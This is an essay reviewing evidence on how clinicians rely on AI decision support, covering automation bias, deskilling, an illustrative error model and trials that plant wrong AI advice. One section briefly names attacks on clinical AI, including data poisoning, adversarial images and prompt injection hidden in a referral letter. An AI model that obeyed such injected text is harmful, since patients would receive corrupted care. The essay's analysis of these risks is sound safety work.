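# Clinicians' reliance on AI decision support, and how such tools can be shown to be safe and secure

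## Clinical AI tools and what it means to rely on them

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations to help them make decisions. Simple forms, such as prescribing systems that warn a doctor about a patient's penicillin allergy, are decades old. Newer forms use machine learning. Developers fit a model to many past cases, and for each new patient the model marks a suspicious area on a scan, estimates a risk or writes out a likely diagnosis. In nearly all of these products, the software advises a doctor or nurse, who makes the decision and must also catch the software's mistakes.

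How well clinicians catch the software's mistakes is much less clear than how accurate the software is. It depends on what the software shows them, whether they could still do the work without it, and whether a mistake is accidental or deliberately caused.

### What the clinician sees

The easiest output to check is a mark on an image. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks suspected lesions on a picture or video, most often polyps during colonoscopy. As the doctor passes a camera through the large bowel, the software draws a box on the live video around anything that resembles a polyp. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnostic performance, describes a trial of 685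 patients in which CADe raised the ADR from 40.4% to 54.8%. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a trial by Ladabaum and colleagues (2023), run under everyday conditions, that found no gain in detection. The doctor can check a box with a second look at one spot, but checking everything outside it takes as much work as it did before the software existed.

A risk score is harder to check. The software calculates the score from the patient's record and triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers did, across 38,455 hospitalisations, it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. As Sánchez notes, clinicians see alarms one patient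 at a time, so they can't judge how accurate a score is across a population, including how many cases it misses.

Some tools give written answers. A large language model (LLM) learns from vast amounts of text to answer questions and draft prose, and a vision-language model also takes images. A doctor types in a case and gets back a few fluent paragraphs with a diagnosis and the reasons for it. Goh and colleagues gave written cases to 50 physicians, half of whom had GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez hypothesizes in a review that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, so doctors can't readily tell when to accept it. That seems plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

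A few tools produce a result without a clinician's judgment. One system screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the image. Such tools raise different problems, because there is no clinician who might start checking the results less carefully.

### How many tools, and how much use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for sale and keeps a public list of those that are AI-enabled. IntuitionLabs, a vendor that tracks the list, counts 1,614 entries in the update of 4 September 2026, compared with 1,451 devices authorised by the end of 2025. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive, because it identifies devices by AI-related terms in their public summaries. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports on a study of the list to the end of 2025, which found that the growth was concentrated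 in specialties that work from images.

None of the authorised devices uses an LLM or other generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). This figure is a little uncertain. In an earlier version of its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, FDA asked manufacturers to disclose LLM functions so that a future update could identify them, which suggests that the agency had no systematic way of counting them at the time. But if the figure is even roughly right, doctors' use of LLMs has grown almost entirely outside device authorisation.

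Many physicians already use AI tools. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reports that 81% use AI in their practices, but the full report, AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), describes the 81% as "awareness or use". Only 72% had at least one use of AI in their own practice, and the other 9% were unsure which uses their practice offered. Much of the use was for reading and paperwork. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care, while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

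The share of doctors who knowingly use AI for diagnosis is closer to one in six than to four in five. This use is hard to separate from others, though, because a doctor who asks for the standard treatment of a condition with one particular patient in mind is getting something close to a recommendation. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) also reports an estimate by OpenEvidence, whose LLM product answers medical questions, that 40% of US doctors use its tool every day. The company's estimate is hard to reconcile with a survey in which 39% reported using AI for research summaries at any frequency.

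Figures for hospitals are older or less specific. ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024, including models for billing and scheduling. Most of these hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and bias, but fewer evaluated all or most of their models. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% had generative AI in their records system in 2024. The most recent figure comes from a market-research survey of 120 US health systems, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026). The survey found that 75% use at least one AI application, clinical or not, up from 59% a year earlier.

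### One patient, from data to action

In an invented but ordinary case, a seventy-year-old woman is on a ward two days after bowel surgery, and the ward's records system calculates a sepsis score.

A clinical AI tool might compute a score from a patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure, which a nurse measures, and a white cell count from the laboratory. The nurse may enter the readings an hour late or in another patient's chart. Someone who has broken into the records system could also change the readings deliberately, and the model would compute a score from them just as it would from true ones.

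The model turns the data into a number, and some errors at this stage originate years earlier, when developers choose the past cases it learns from and decide what it should predict. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients. When the researchers simulated using a direct measure of illness instead, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Attackers can also cause errors at this stage through data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from or later retrieves facts from, so that its outputs are wrong. Even a sound model may be used on a patient unlike any in its training data. *Artificial intelligence,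 bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes how the model may then not "fail safely" but instead confidently predict low risk.

An on-screen banner then alerts staff if the number crosses a threshold set by the hospital. A low threshold overwhelms staff with false alarms, but raising it means more real cases trigger no alert. A faulty software update can also stop the banner from appearing, as can ransomware, malicious software that locks a hospital's computers until the hospital pays.

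The doctor on duty then makes a judgment, and she can gather evidence that the model lacks. She can ask the patient how she feels, press on her abdomen and repeat the blood test. But she also has eleven other patients. The banner prompts her to look at this one, and without it she may never come to the bedside to gather that evidence.

The last step is to act, either by giving antibiotics and taking blood cultures or by waiting. This step can fail even after good judgement if the order gets lost or the drug arrives late. It can also affect the next version of the score, because developers may build that version from records that include her treatment and its outcome.

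The type of attack depends on the tool. The typical attack on image software is an adversarial example, an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gives a wrong output. The typical attack on an LLM is prompt injection, text or image content that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. This content could be a line hidden in a referral letter.

### Accidents and adversaries

Safety here concerns harm from error or unintentional misuse, while security concerns harm from an adversary. Security engineers divide what an adversary can damage into confidentiality (who can see the data), integrity (whether data and outputs are what they should be) and availability (whether staff can use the system when they need it). On a ward, a leaked medical history would be a loss of confidentiality, a falsified blood result a loss of integrity, and a blank screen a loss of availability.

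An accident and an attack can look identical to a doctor, since both can produce a wrong score, but evidence about one doesn't apply to the other. If a tool errs on 3% of a representative sample of patients, a hospital has some idea of what to expect from accidents, which aren't targeted. It can't use that rate to predict the effects of an attack, because an attacker chooses the patient, the moment and the kind of mistake, and has good reason to choose a mistake that looks normal.

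Even so, safety and security analyses both tend to end with the claim that a clinician reviews every output. This is convenient because developers can't remove every error from a model or close every route into a hospital network. The clinician sees the output before it affects the patient, has independent evidence to check it against, and is accountable under her licence.

That line holds only under three conditions, which Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, borrows from Zhang and colleagues. The clinician can recognise a wrong output (detectability), she can correct or override it without disproportionate effort (correctability), and the output can't by itself close the diagnosis or trigger a consequential action (non-criticality). A box wrongly drawn around a harmless fold of bowel meets all three. A sepsis alarm that never fires fails the first, and Greengrass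 warns against treating a missing alert as evidence that the disease is absent. The conditions don't cover some security failures. When records leak, nothing changes on the doctor's screen to alert her. When the system goes down, she has no output to check and must do the tool's work herself.

### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough independent checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues: "the tendency to use automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". The bias can take the form of an error of commission, in which the clinician acts on wrong advice, or an error of omission, in which she misses something because the tool failed to flag it.

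*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes an experiment in which participants prescribed with the help of alerts that were sometimes wrong. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software gave no alert about a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. This last comparison matters most because it rules out the explanation that the errors were simply hard to spot.

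Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. General suspicion isn't the remedy for over-reliance, because a doctor who ignores a good tool also harms patients. *From authoring to editing*, a framework for training junior doctors who use AI to draft visit notes, therefore counts both under-trust and over-trust as failures. Trainees also rate how thoroughly they think they caught the draft's errors, then compare that rating with how many they actually caught.

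Nobody knows at the bedside whether the AI's advice is right, since a clinician who knew would not need it. Observers can therefore judge reliance only over many cases, once the correct answers are known. Counting overrides, the cases where a clinician departs from the AI's advice, doesn't help much. Two doctors may each override one recommendation in ten, and one of them may be rejecting advice that was correct.

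### Skill, heavy use and dependence

Those definitions concern a single decision, while three other terms describe how using a tool can affect a clinician's skills over months and years. Deskilling is the loss of a skill the clinician once had, seen when they perform worse without the tool. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because the tool did the work. Mis-skilling is learning wrong habits or beliefs from a tool's errors. *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025), a short article in *The Lancet*, sets out all three.

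The evidence for deskilling, mis-skilling and never-skilling is very uneven. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, finds direct clinical evidence for deskilling, a randomised trial for mis-skilling (Teng and colleagues, 2026), and only a conceptual model for never-skilling. The evidence for deskilling is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from one observational study of colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists published objections to that study, including that the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection. Mis-skilling is easy to confuse with automation bias. A doctor who follows one bad suggestion shows automation bias, which becomes mis-skilling only if the doctor retains the wrong idea and applies it to later cases.

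A clinician depends on a tool to the extent that she performs worse without it, however often she uses it. An endoscopist might run CADe in every procedure for five years and find just as many adenomas on the day it breaks. Another doctor might consult an LLM once a month, always for the same kind of case, and be unable to manage that kind of case without it. Measuring dependence therefore requires testing clinicians with the tool off. Usage statistics like the AMA's can't show whether doctors depend on AI, and neither can good results with the tool on, since, as Greengrass argues, assisted performance is a poor guide to what the clinician has learned.

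What clinicians delegate to AI probably matters more than how often they delegate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, distinguishes cognitive offloading, in which trainees delegate retrieval and administration so they can focus on the reasoning, from cognitive outsourcing, in which they delegate the reasoning itself. The distinction is useful, though in practice a single request to an LLM often involves both.

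Dependence isn't always a mistake, either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* grants that clinician and AI together are often more capable, even if the clinician alone may have become less so. A hospital could reasonably accept that trade if the tool were accurate and always available, but clinical software has downtime, periods when failure or attack makes it unavailable. A department whose endoscopists have kept their skill can work through a week without CADe much as it did before buying it. One that depends on the software has to postpone procedures or accept that it will miss more adenomas until the software is restored.

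## Why checking the machine can fail, and how skill may fade

The worry that people make poor backups for machines is older than clinical AI, and much of the theory comes from industrial plants and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered plants where a computer controls the process and a human operator supervises. She observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then mostly watches the computer and steps in when it fails, but people are bad at watching for rare failures and stepping in quickly.

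Bainbridge's main irony is that a plant's owners install a computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, then ask the operator to check that it is working well. She called this "an impossible task". The computer follows its rules faster than any person can and takes more variables into account, so the operator can't check each step as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the owners bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

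Doctors are usually better placed to check the machine than Bainbridge's operator, because they can examine the patient and order another test. That advantage shrinks as tools start to find things that doctors can't see for themselves.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its terms for problems in how people use and design automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how people will then perform, so that the human role becomes a by-product of the automation. They argue that abuse can cause both misuse and disuse.

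They trace much disuse to false alarms, which often come from setting an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 patients have a condition, and that an alarm goes off for 9 of them and for 5% of everyone else. It produces about 50 false alarms for 9 true ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. Nurses who learn to dismiss it are responding to their experience, and more training would do little because the problem comes from the alarm's threshold.

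### How a clinician misses an error

Automation bias has several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Researchers had typically studied it separately from automation bias until Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the two together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It therefore has more to do with how people divide their attention than with laziness. A doctor with eleven other patients, for example, focuses on the work that nobody else will do and checks the sepsis score less because it seems to need no attention.

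Workload doesn't always have this effect, though. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko (1972), who observed that operators left most decisions to the computer when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy. Parasuraman and Riley say that trust, workload and risk all influence how people use automation, but that interactions between these factors and large differences between individuals make this use difficult to predict. We therefore can't assume that clinicians on a busy ward will be complacent.

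Some reduction in checking is also reasonable, because checking a reliable tool takes attention away from other things. But clinicians have little information for deciding how much less to check. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, relays a question from the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello. She asked whether it is fair to hold a physician responsible for missing an AI's error when the AI was right the last 20 times. A tool that is wrong in one case out of ten still has a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right, and a tool that is wrong in one case out of twenty has a 36% chance, so 20 correct answers can make a tool seem more reliable than it is.

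Rare errors are hard to catch even for someone with nothing else to do. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's vigilance studies, which found that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that plants need automatic alarms to detect rare faults, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Doctors can presumably also tick a box to confirm that they have reviewed an AI's output without taking it in. The half-hour limit may not apply to medicine, since a radiologist makes a decision about every scan rather than just waiting for something to happen.

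Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose another reason light work can be harmful. In their theory, a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit the task, so someone with an easy job has less attention available if the job suddenly becomes hard. If they are right, a hospital can't make checking reliable just by giving clinicians less to do.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, and it can affect even a doctor who is paying full attention. If the software suggests pneumonia before she looks at a chest X-ray, she may look for signs of pneumonia and give too little thought to heart failure. One remedy is to have her commit to an answer before she sees the AI's. In AAMCNews' *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, Wachter proposes that the software occasionally ask clinicians for their own opinion first. This removes the anchor,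 but the doctor may still give up a correct answer after she sees the AI's. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, a philosophical article on medical expertise, notes that clinicians may do this when an algorithm misleads them.

Time pressure differs from all of these because the clinician may know she should check but be unable to. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this and must act on minimal information. A doctor called by an alarm to an unfamiliar patient is in much the same position.

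Checking also takes time. Bainbridge reports a study by Ephrath (1980) in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A hospital that tells its doctors to work out every case independently and then review the AI's answer may therefore get safer decisions, but it shouldn't expect to save time.

### How the ability to check may fade

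In the cases described so far, the clinician could have caught the error if she had looked properly. Over time, she may lose the ability to recognise such errors, or never acquire it.

In a study that Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting the target. She argues that physical skills, especially timing, deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because how easily people recall something depends on how often they use it. Operators also usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than normal.

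Bainbridge also raised a concern that the first people to monitor an automated process hide the problem. They had once run the process by hand and were "riding on their skills", which later operators would never get the chance to develop. So if a hospital's senior doctors supervise AI well today, that is little evidence of how well its current students will do in twenty years.

Her argument is plausible, but she didn't measure skill loss. The study of operators compared experienced and inexperienced people but didn't follow anyone who had stopped practising. Medical studies that take the AI away from clinicians test the idea more directly.

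Cognitive offloading, in the broad sense of leaving any mental work to an aid, can weaken skill even when the amount of practice stays the same. An endoscopist who uses CADe still performs every colonoscopy herself, but she might search the bowel wall less actively because the software is searching it too. Bainbridge saw a similar risk in very good displays. People remember information better when they have to think about its meaning, so operators may learn less about a process from a display that lets them skip that thinking.

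El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) apply this idea to trainees in *Deskilling dilemma*, an opinion article on medical education. They argue that learners do well when familiar prompts guide their reasoning and do worse when the prompts are missing or misleading. In their view, relying on AI also makes learners less confident in their own decisions, which leads them to rely on it more. They further claim that offloading reduces activity in brain regions that handle planning and memory. This claim deserves caution because they cite only one article for it, which is about the behavioural effects of using AI in diagnosis.

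Bainbridge warned that automation can also make the hard parts of a job harder by removing the easy ones. Wachter expects the same in primary care, where a doctor's day now mixes complicated patients with routine blood pressure checks. If AI takes over the routine visits, he says in KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), the doctor is left with "a centrifuged sample of tough patients". Trainees may lose both a rest between hard cases and the chance to learn from common conditions what a typical case looks like, which they need to know to spot an unusual one.

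### Counting the errors that remain

A simple model shows how these problems affect patients. A final decision can be wrong because the AI was wrong and the clinician didn't correct it, or because the AI was right and the clinician wrongly overrode it:

Final error rate = P(AI wrong) × P(not corrected, given AI wrong) + P(AI right) × P(wrongly overridden, given AI right)

P stands for probability. "Corrected" means the clinician reached the right answer, because replacing the AI's wrong diagnosis with another wrong one doesn't help the patient.

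Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinician working alone makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and an AI makes 50 in the same cases. When she checks the AI's answers, she corrects 60% of its errors, leaving 20, but wrongly overrides 2% of its 950 right answers, adding 19. Together they make 39 errors, fewer than either makes alone.

Now suppose that she becomes complacent or loses skill, and corrects only 30% of the AI's errors. That leaves 35, and the same 19 wrong overrides bring the total to 54. A hospital comparing this with the 100 errors from before it bought the tool would be pleased, but the AI alone would make only 50. With these numbers, her review reduces errors only if she corrects more than 38% of the AI's mistakes, because below that level her wrong overrides outnumber her corrections.

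The results change if the AI is attacked or unavailable. Suppose that an attack makes the AI wrong in 300 cases. The clinician who corrects 30% of its errors leaves 210 uncorrected and wrongly overrides 14 right answers, for a total of 224 errors. If the tool is down instead, she works alone and makes 150 errors, assuming her unaided error rate has risen from 10% to 15%. The table compares her with a colleague who still corrects 60% of the AI's errors and whose unaided skill has not declined.

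| Errors per 1,000 cases (illustrative) | Corrects 60%, skill kept | Corrects 30%, skill faded |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 39 | 54 |
| Attack makes the AI wrong in 300 cases | 134 | 224 |
| Tool unavailable | 100 | 150 |

The two clinicians differ by 15 errors per 1,000 cases in normal use and by 90 under attack. A study in ordinary conditions would therefore understate how much it matters that one of them has stopped checking properly.

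Annual averages also hide the problem. Suppose the clinician with faded skill has 49 normal weeks in a year, two weeks under an attack that nobody notices and one week without the tool, with the same number of patients each week. Her average is about 62 errors per 1,000 cases, well below the 100 she made before the hospital bought the AI. But patients who come during the attack face more than twice the risk they would face if the hospital had never bought it. So the tool can reduce errors overall and still make them rise more steeply when something goes wrong.

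A better AI doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose the developer halves the AI's errors from 50 to 25, and the clinician, who now sees errors less often, corrects 20% of them instead of 60%. Twenty errors still get through, as before. These figures are made up to illustrate the point, and a real improvement might well reduce the total. But a hospital can't work out the benefit of an upgrade from the AI's accuracy alone.

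Among other simplifications, the model counts every error equally, although a missed cancer matters more than an unnecessary blood test. It also assumes that the clinician corrects the same share of errors during an attack as on a normal day. Plausible-looking errors would lower that share, while a sudden run of strange results might raise it by making her suspicious.

### The case for letting some skills go

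The same numbers support the strongest argument against worrying about deskilling. In the example, a clinician with faded skill makes 54 errors with the tool, while a fully skilled clinician makes 100 without it. A case that a doctor handles unaided to stay in practice is therefore nearly twice as likely to go wrong as one handled with the tool. Skill matters because it helps patients, so on this view it makes little sense to harm them now to preserve a skill that may rarely be needed.

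Medicine has also given up skills before. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, recalls young colleagues who had trained in laparoscopic surgery, which uses small cuts and a camera. He worried about how they would deal with complications, because they didn't know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they don't need to open it, because the technology has improved enough to handle many of those complications.

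Wachter wants medical schools to identify "legacy competencies" that are no longer worth the time. He doubts that students need to know how ten seizure drugs work or to memorise the Krebs cycle, the series of chemical reactions by which cells release energy. But when he chaired a national conference on AI in medical education, the Krebs cycle was the only item that everyone was willing to drop. Topol (2026) goes further and suggests that the conventional reading of medical images, in which a doctor answers a specific question such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, may become obsolete.

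Doctors could also put the saved effort to better use. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse (1981) in which pilots reported planning more during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, presumably because they no longer had to fly the plane by hand. Wachter sees something similar with AI scribes, which draft the notes of a visit and let the doctor look at the patient instead of the screen. But in Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), he says a health system might use the few minutes saved to add one more patient to his daily schedule. Managers therefore partly decide whether automation frees doctors to think.

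I find this argument convincing for some skills and weak for others, depending on whether clinicians still need the skill to supervise the tool, handle cases it can't, or keep working when it is down.

Clinicians don't need to be able to recite the Krebs cycle to see that a suggested diagnosis doesn't fit the patient, but they do need diagnostic reasoning. Wachter says that students must remain expert in it, at least for now. He believes that professionals need to be decent at a skill without AI to work well with it. Reading images is a harder case. If Topol is right that conventional reading is disappearing, hospitals can't keep relying on radiologists to catch the software's mistakes. They would need another check, such as a biopsy or a comparison with what later happened to the patient.

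Doctors who keep their diagnostic skills may still be unable to supervise an AI. Germenis argues that precision medicine, which groups patients by features such as molecular markers and predicted risk, is changing the disease categories that doctors learned to recognise. A doctor might diagnose a disease as well as ever but have no way to judge whether an algorithm has put her patient in the right subgroup. Practising without the AI wouldn't help her, because she would be practising diagnosis rather than subgroup assignment.

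Chehade's story is most useful for thinking about exceptions. Giving up open surgery was reasonable to the extent that surgeons gained another way to deal with complications. His account is one surgeon's recollection, and surgeons still convert some laparoscopic operations to open ones, so he probably overstates how completely the need for open surgery has disappeared. The comparison with AI is also loose, since a laparoscopic surgeon still performs the operation herself. Wachter makes the bolder claim that you could probably teach a high school student to do a colonoscopy with an AI-enabled scope. CADe takes over part of the search, but it doesn't steer the scope, remove the polyp or stop the bleeding if the removal goes badly. An operator trained only to follow its boxes would therefore need someone more skilled close by.

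How much unaided skill staff need for downtime depends on how long the work can wait. For industrial plants, Bainbridge advised shutting the process down automatically if that is simple and cheap, and keeping people in practice if it isn't. A clinic might accept some loss of unaided skill in routine screening colonoscopy, because it can postpone the procedures for a week. Sepsis can't wait, so ward staff need to recognise a deteriorating patient without a score. If they rarely do so in normal work, the hospital has to give them practice some other way. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or a simulator where that was impractical. She also pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice from real failures.

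## Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice

Nobody at the bedside knows which of an AI's outputs are wrong, so researchers measure how often clinicians correct errors by planting the errors themselves. They take patient cases with known diagnoses, attach AI advice to each one and make some of the advice wrong. They then randomly assign clinicians to see either the sound advice or the altered advice. Because everyone works on the same cases and the assignment is random, a large enough difference in scores can be attributed to the advice.

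The cases are usually vignettes, written descriptions of a patient's history, examination and test results that a doctor works through at a computer.

The measured effect of wrong advice depends on which groups the researchers compare. Suppose doctors score 70% without AI, 85% with sound advice and 60% with wrong advice. A trial that compares only the last two groups would show a loss of 25 points. But the wrong advice made doctors only 10 points worse than they would have been alone, and the other 15 points are the improvement that sound advice would have brought. To separate the two, researchers need a third group that works without AI, which many trials leave out.

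Researchers ran such experiments before LLMs reached clinics. *Do as AI say* (2021) tested how advice influenced physicians' decisions in eight cases that radiologists had chosen. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong AI ratings misled even very experienced radiologists. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased models. Showing the clinicians which parts of an X-ray the model had relied on did little to protect them from the biased advice.

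### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of this kind that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran with an LLM in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

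The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could read ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them, and they also had conventional reference sources. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians scored each answer on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the answer came from.

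The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The researchers also scored each physician's top-ranked diagnosis. According to the registry entry on MedPath, the most accurate diagnosis earned full marks and a clinically reasonable alternative earned half. On that measure the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

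These averages cover all six vignettes, although the advice differed in only three. If both groups used the sound advice in the other three equally well, the physicians given erroneous advice scored about 28 points lower on the three that differed. The groups may not have used it equally well, since a physician who spotted one error could have grown suspicious of good recommendations too. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

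The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the 14-point difference was harm from wrong advice and how much was the lost benefit of correct advice. Everyone took the course, so its value is also unknown. But it didn't fully protect these physicians from the model's errors, even though they were free not to consult the model.

### Students, confidence and experience

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, did include a group without AI. The participants were 111 medical students who had finished their foundational courses but hadn't started their main clinical rotations. Each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. The group without AI had no explanations, a second group had correct AI-generated explanations, and a third had misleading ones, in which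 true premises often led to a false conclusion.

*Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* (Solan, 2026), a news report on the trial, gives students' scores as 21% without explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones. In the group shown misleading explanations, 70% of wrong answers were the option the explanation promoted. That works out at about 64% of all the group's answers, compared with about 20% among students who saw no explanation.

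A score of 21% is close to what a student would get by guessing among five options, so these students had little knowledge of their own to check an explanation against. The trial is therefore better evidence about complete novices than about doctors. Correct explanations barely helped, which is puzzling because students who follow a wrong explanation should follow a right one just as readily. Perhaps the misleading explanations promoted one option more forcefully than the correct ones did. The wording did matter, as 82% of students chose the promoted answer on the most persuasive questions and 42% did on the less persuasive ones.

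Students' average confidence on a three-point scale rose from 1.42 without explanations to about 1.9 with either kind. In the misleading group, students were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so their confidence would not have helped them notice their mistakes. In a mammography study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who saw the AI's output changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. The study had no group that took a second look without AI, so some of the extra confidence may have come from looking twice.

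*AI as Teammate* cites this trial as evidence of mis-skilling. The trial is better evidence of automation bias, because the students had the AI's explanation available for each question and the researchers didn't test them later without it.

Experience seems to offer some protection. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections with advice that was right 86% of the time. Accuracy rose overall, and the most experienced physicians did best. Students were the most likely to follow wrong advice, and they also tended to stick with a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. The least experienced physicians were the next most likely to make either error. MIT's news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that, in a dermatology study, wrong output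 with an explanation was most likely to mislead the people with the least medical knowledge.

These comparisons suggest that knowing when to trust the AI takes much the same knowledge as making the diagnosis. If so, a clinician who loses that knowledge would get worse at both rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice. But the comparisons are between different people, so they don't show what happens when one doctor's skill fades.

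### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two online experiments with 223 physicians to test whether doctors would discover a faulty tool by watching what happens to their patients.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug helped both groups equally in the first experiment and helped nobody in the second. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

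| | Drug helps both groups | Drug helps nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians analysed | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with drug / without | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Share given the drug: "high" / "low" label | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Rated effectiveness: "high" / "low" label | 69.5 / 51 | 67.6 / 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about ten fewer patients with the "low" label than with the "high" label. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, the false labels led to about five fewer recoveries per physician.

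In the first experiment, the physicians treated nearly every patient labeled "high", which left about three untreated patients for comparison. The lack of untreated patients can't explain all of the results, because in the second experiment the average physician treated about 11 patients labeled "low" and left 19 untreated. Both groups recovered at the same rate, but physicians still rated the useless drug at 47.

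The AI caused only part of that error. People often overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and neither experiment had a group without labels, so we don't know how much these physicians would have overrated it without the AI. The gap of about 20 points between the two ratings shows the effect of the labels. Labels from a laboratory test or a senior colleague might also have produced a gap, but the experiments didn't test this.

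Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons help justify giving the drug more often to one group, at least at first, but they are a weaker defence of the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

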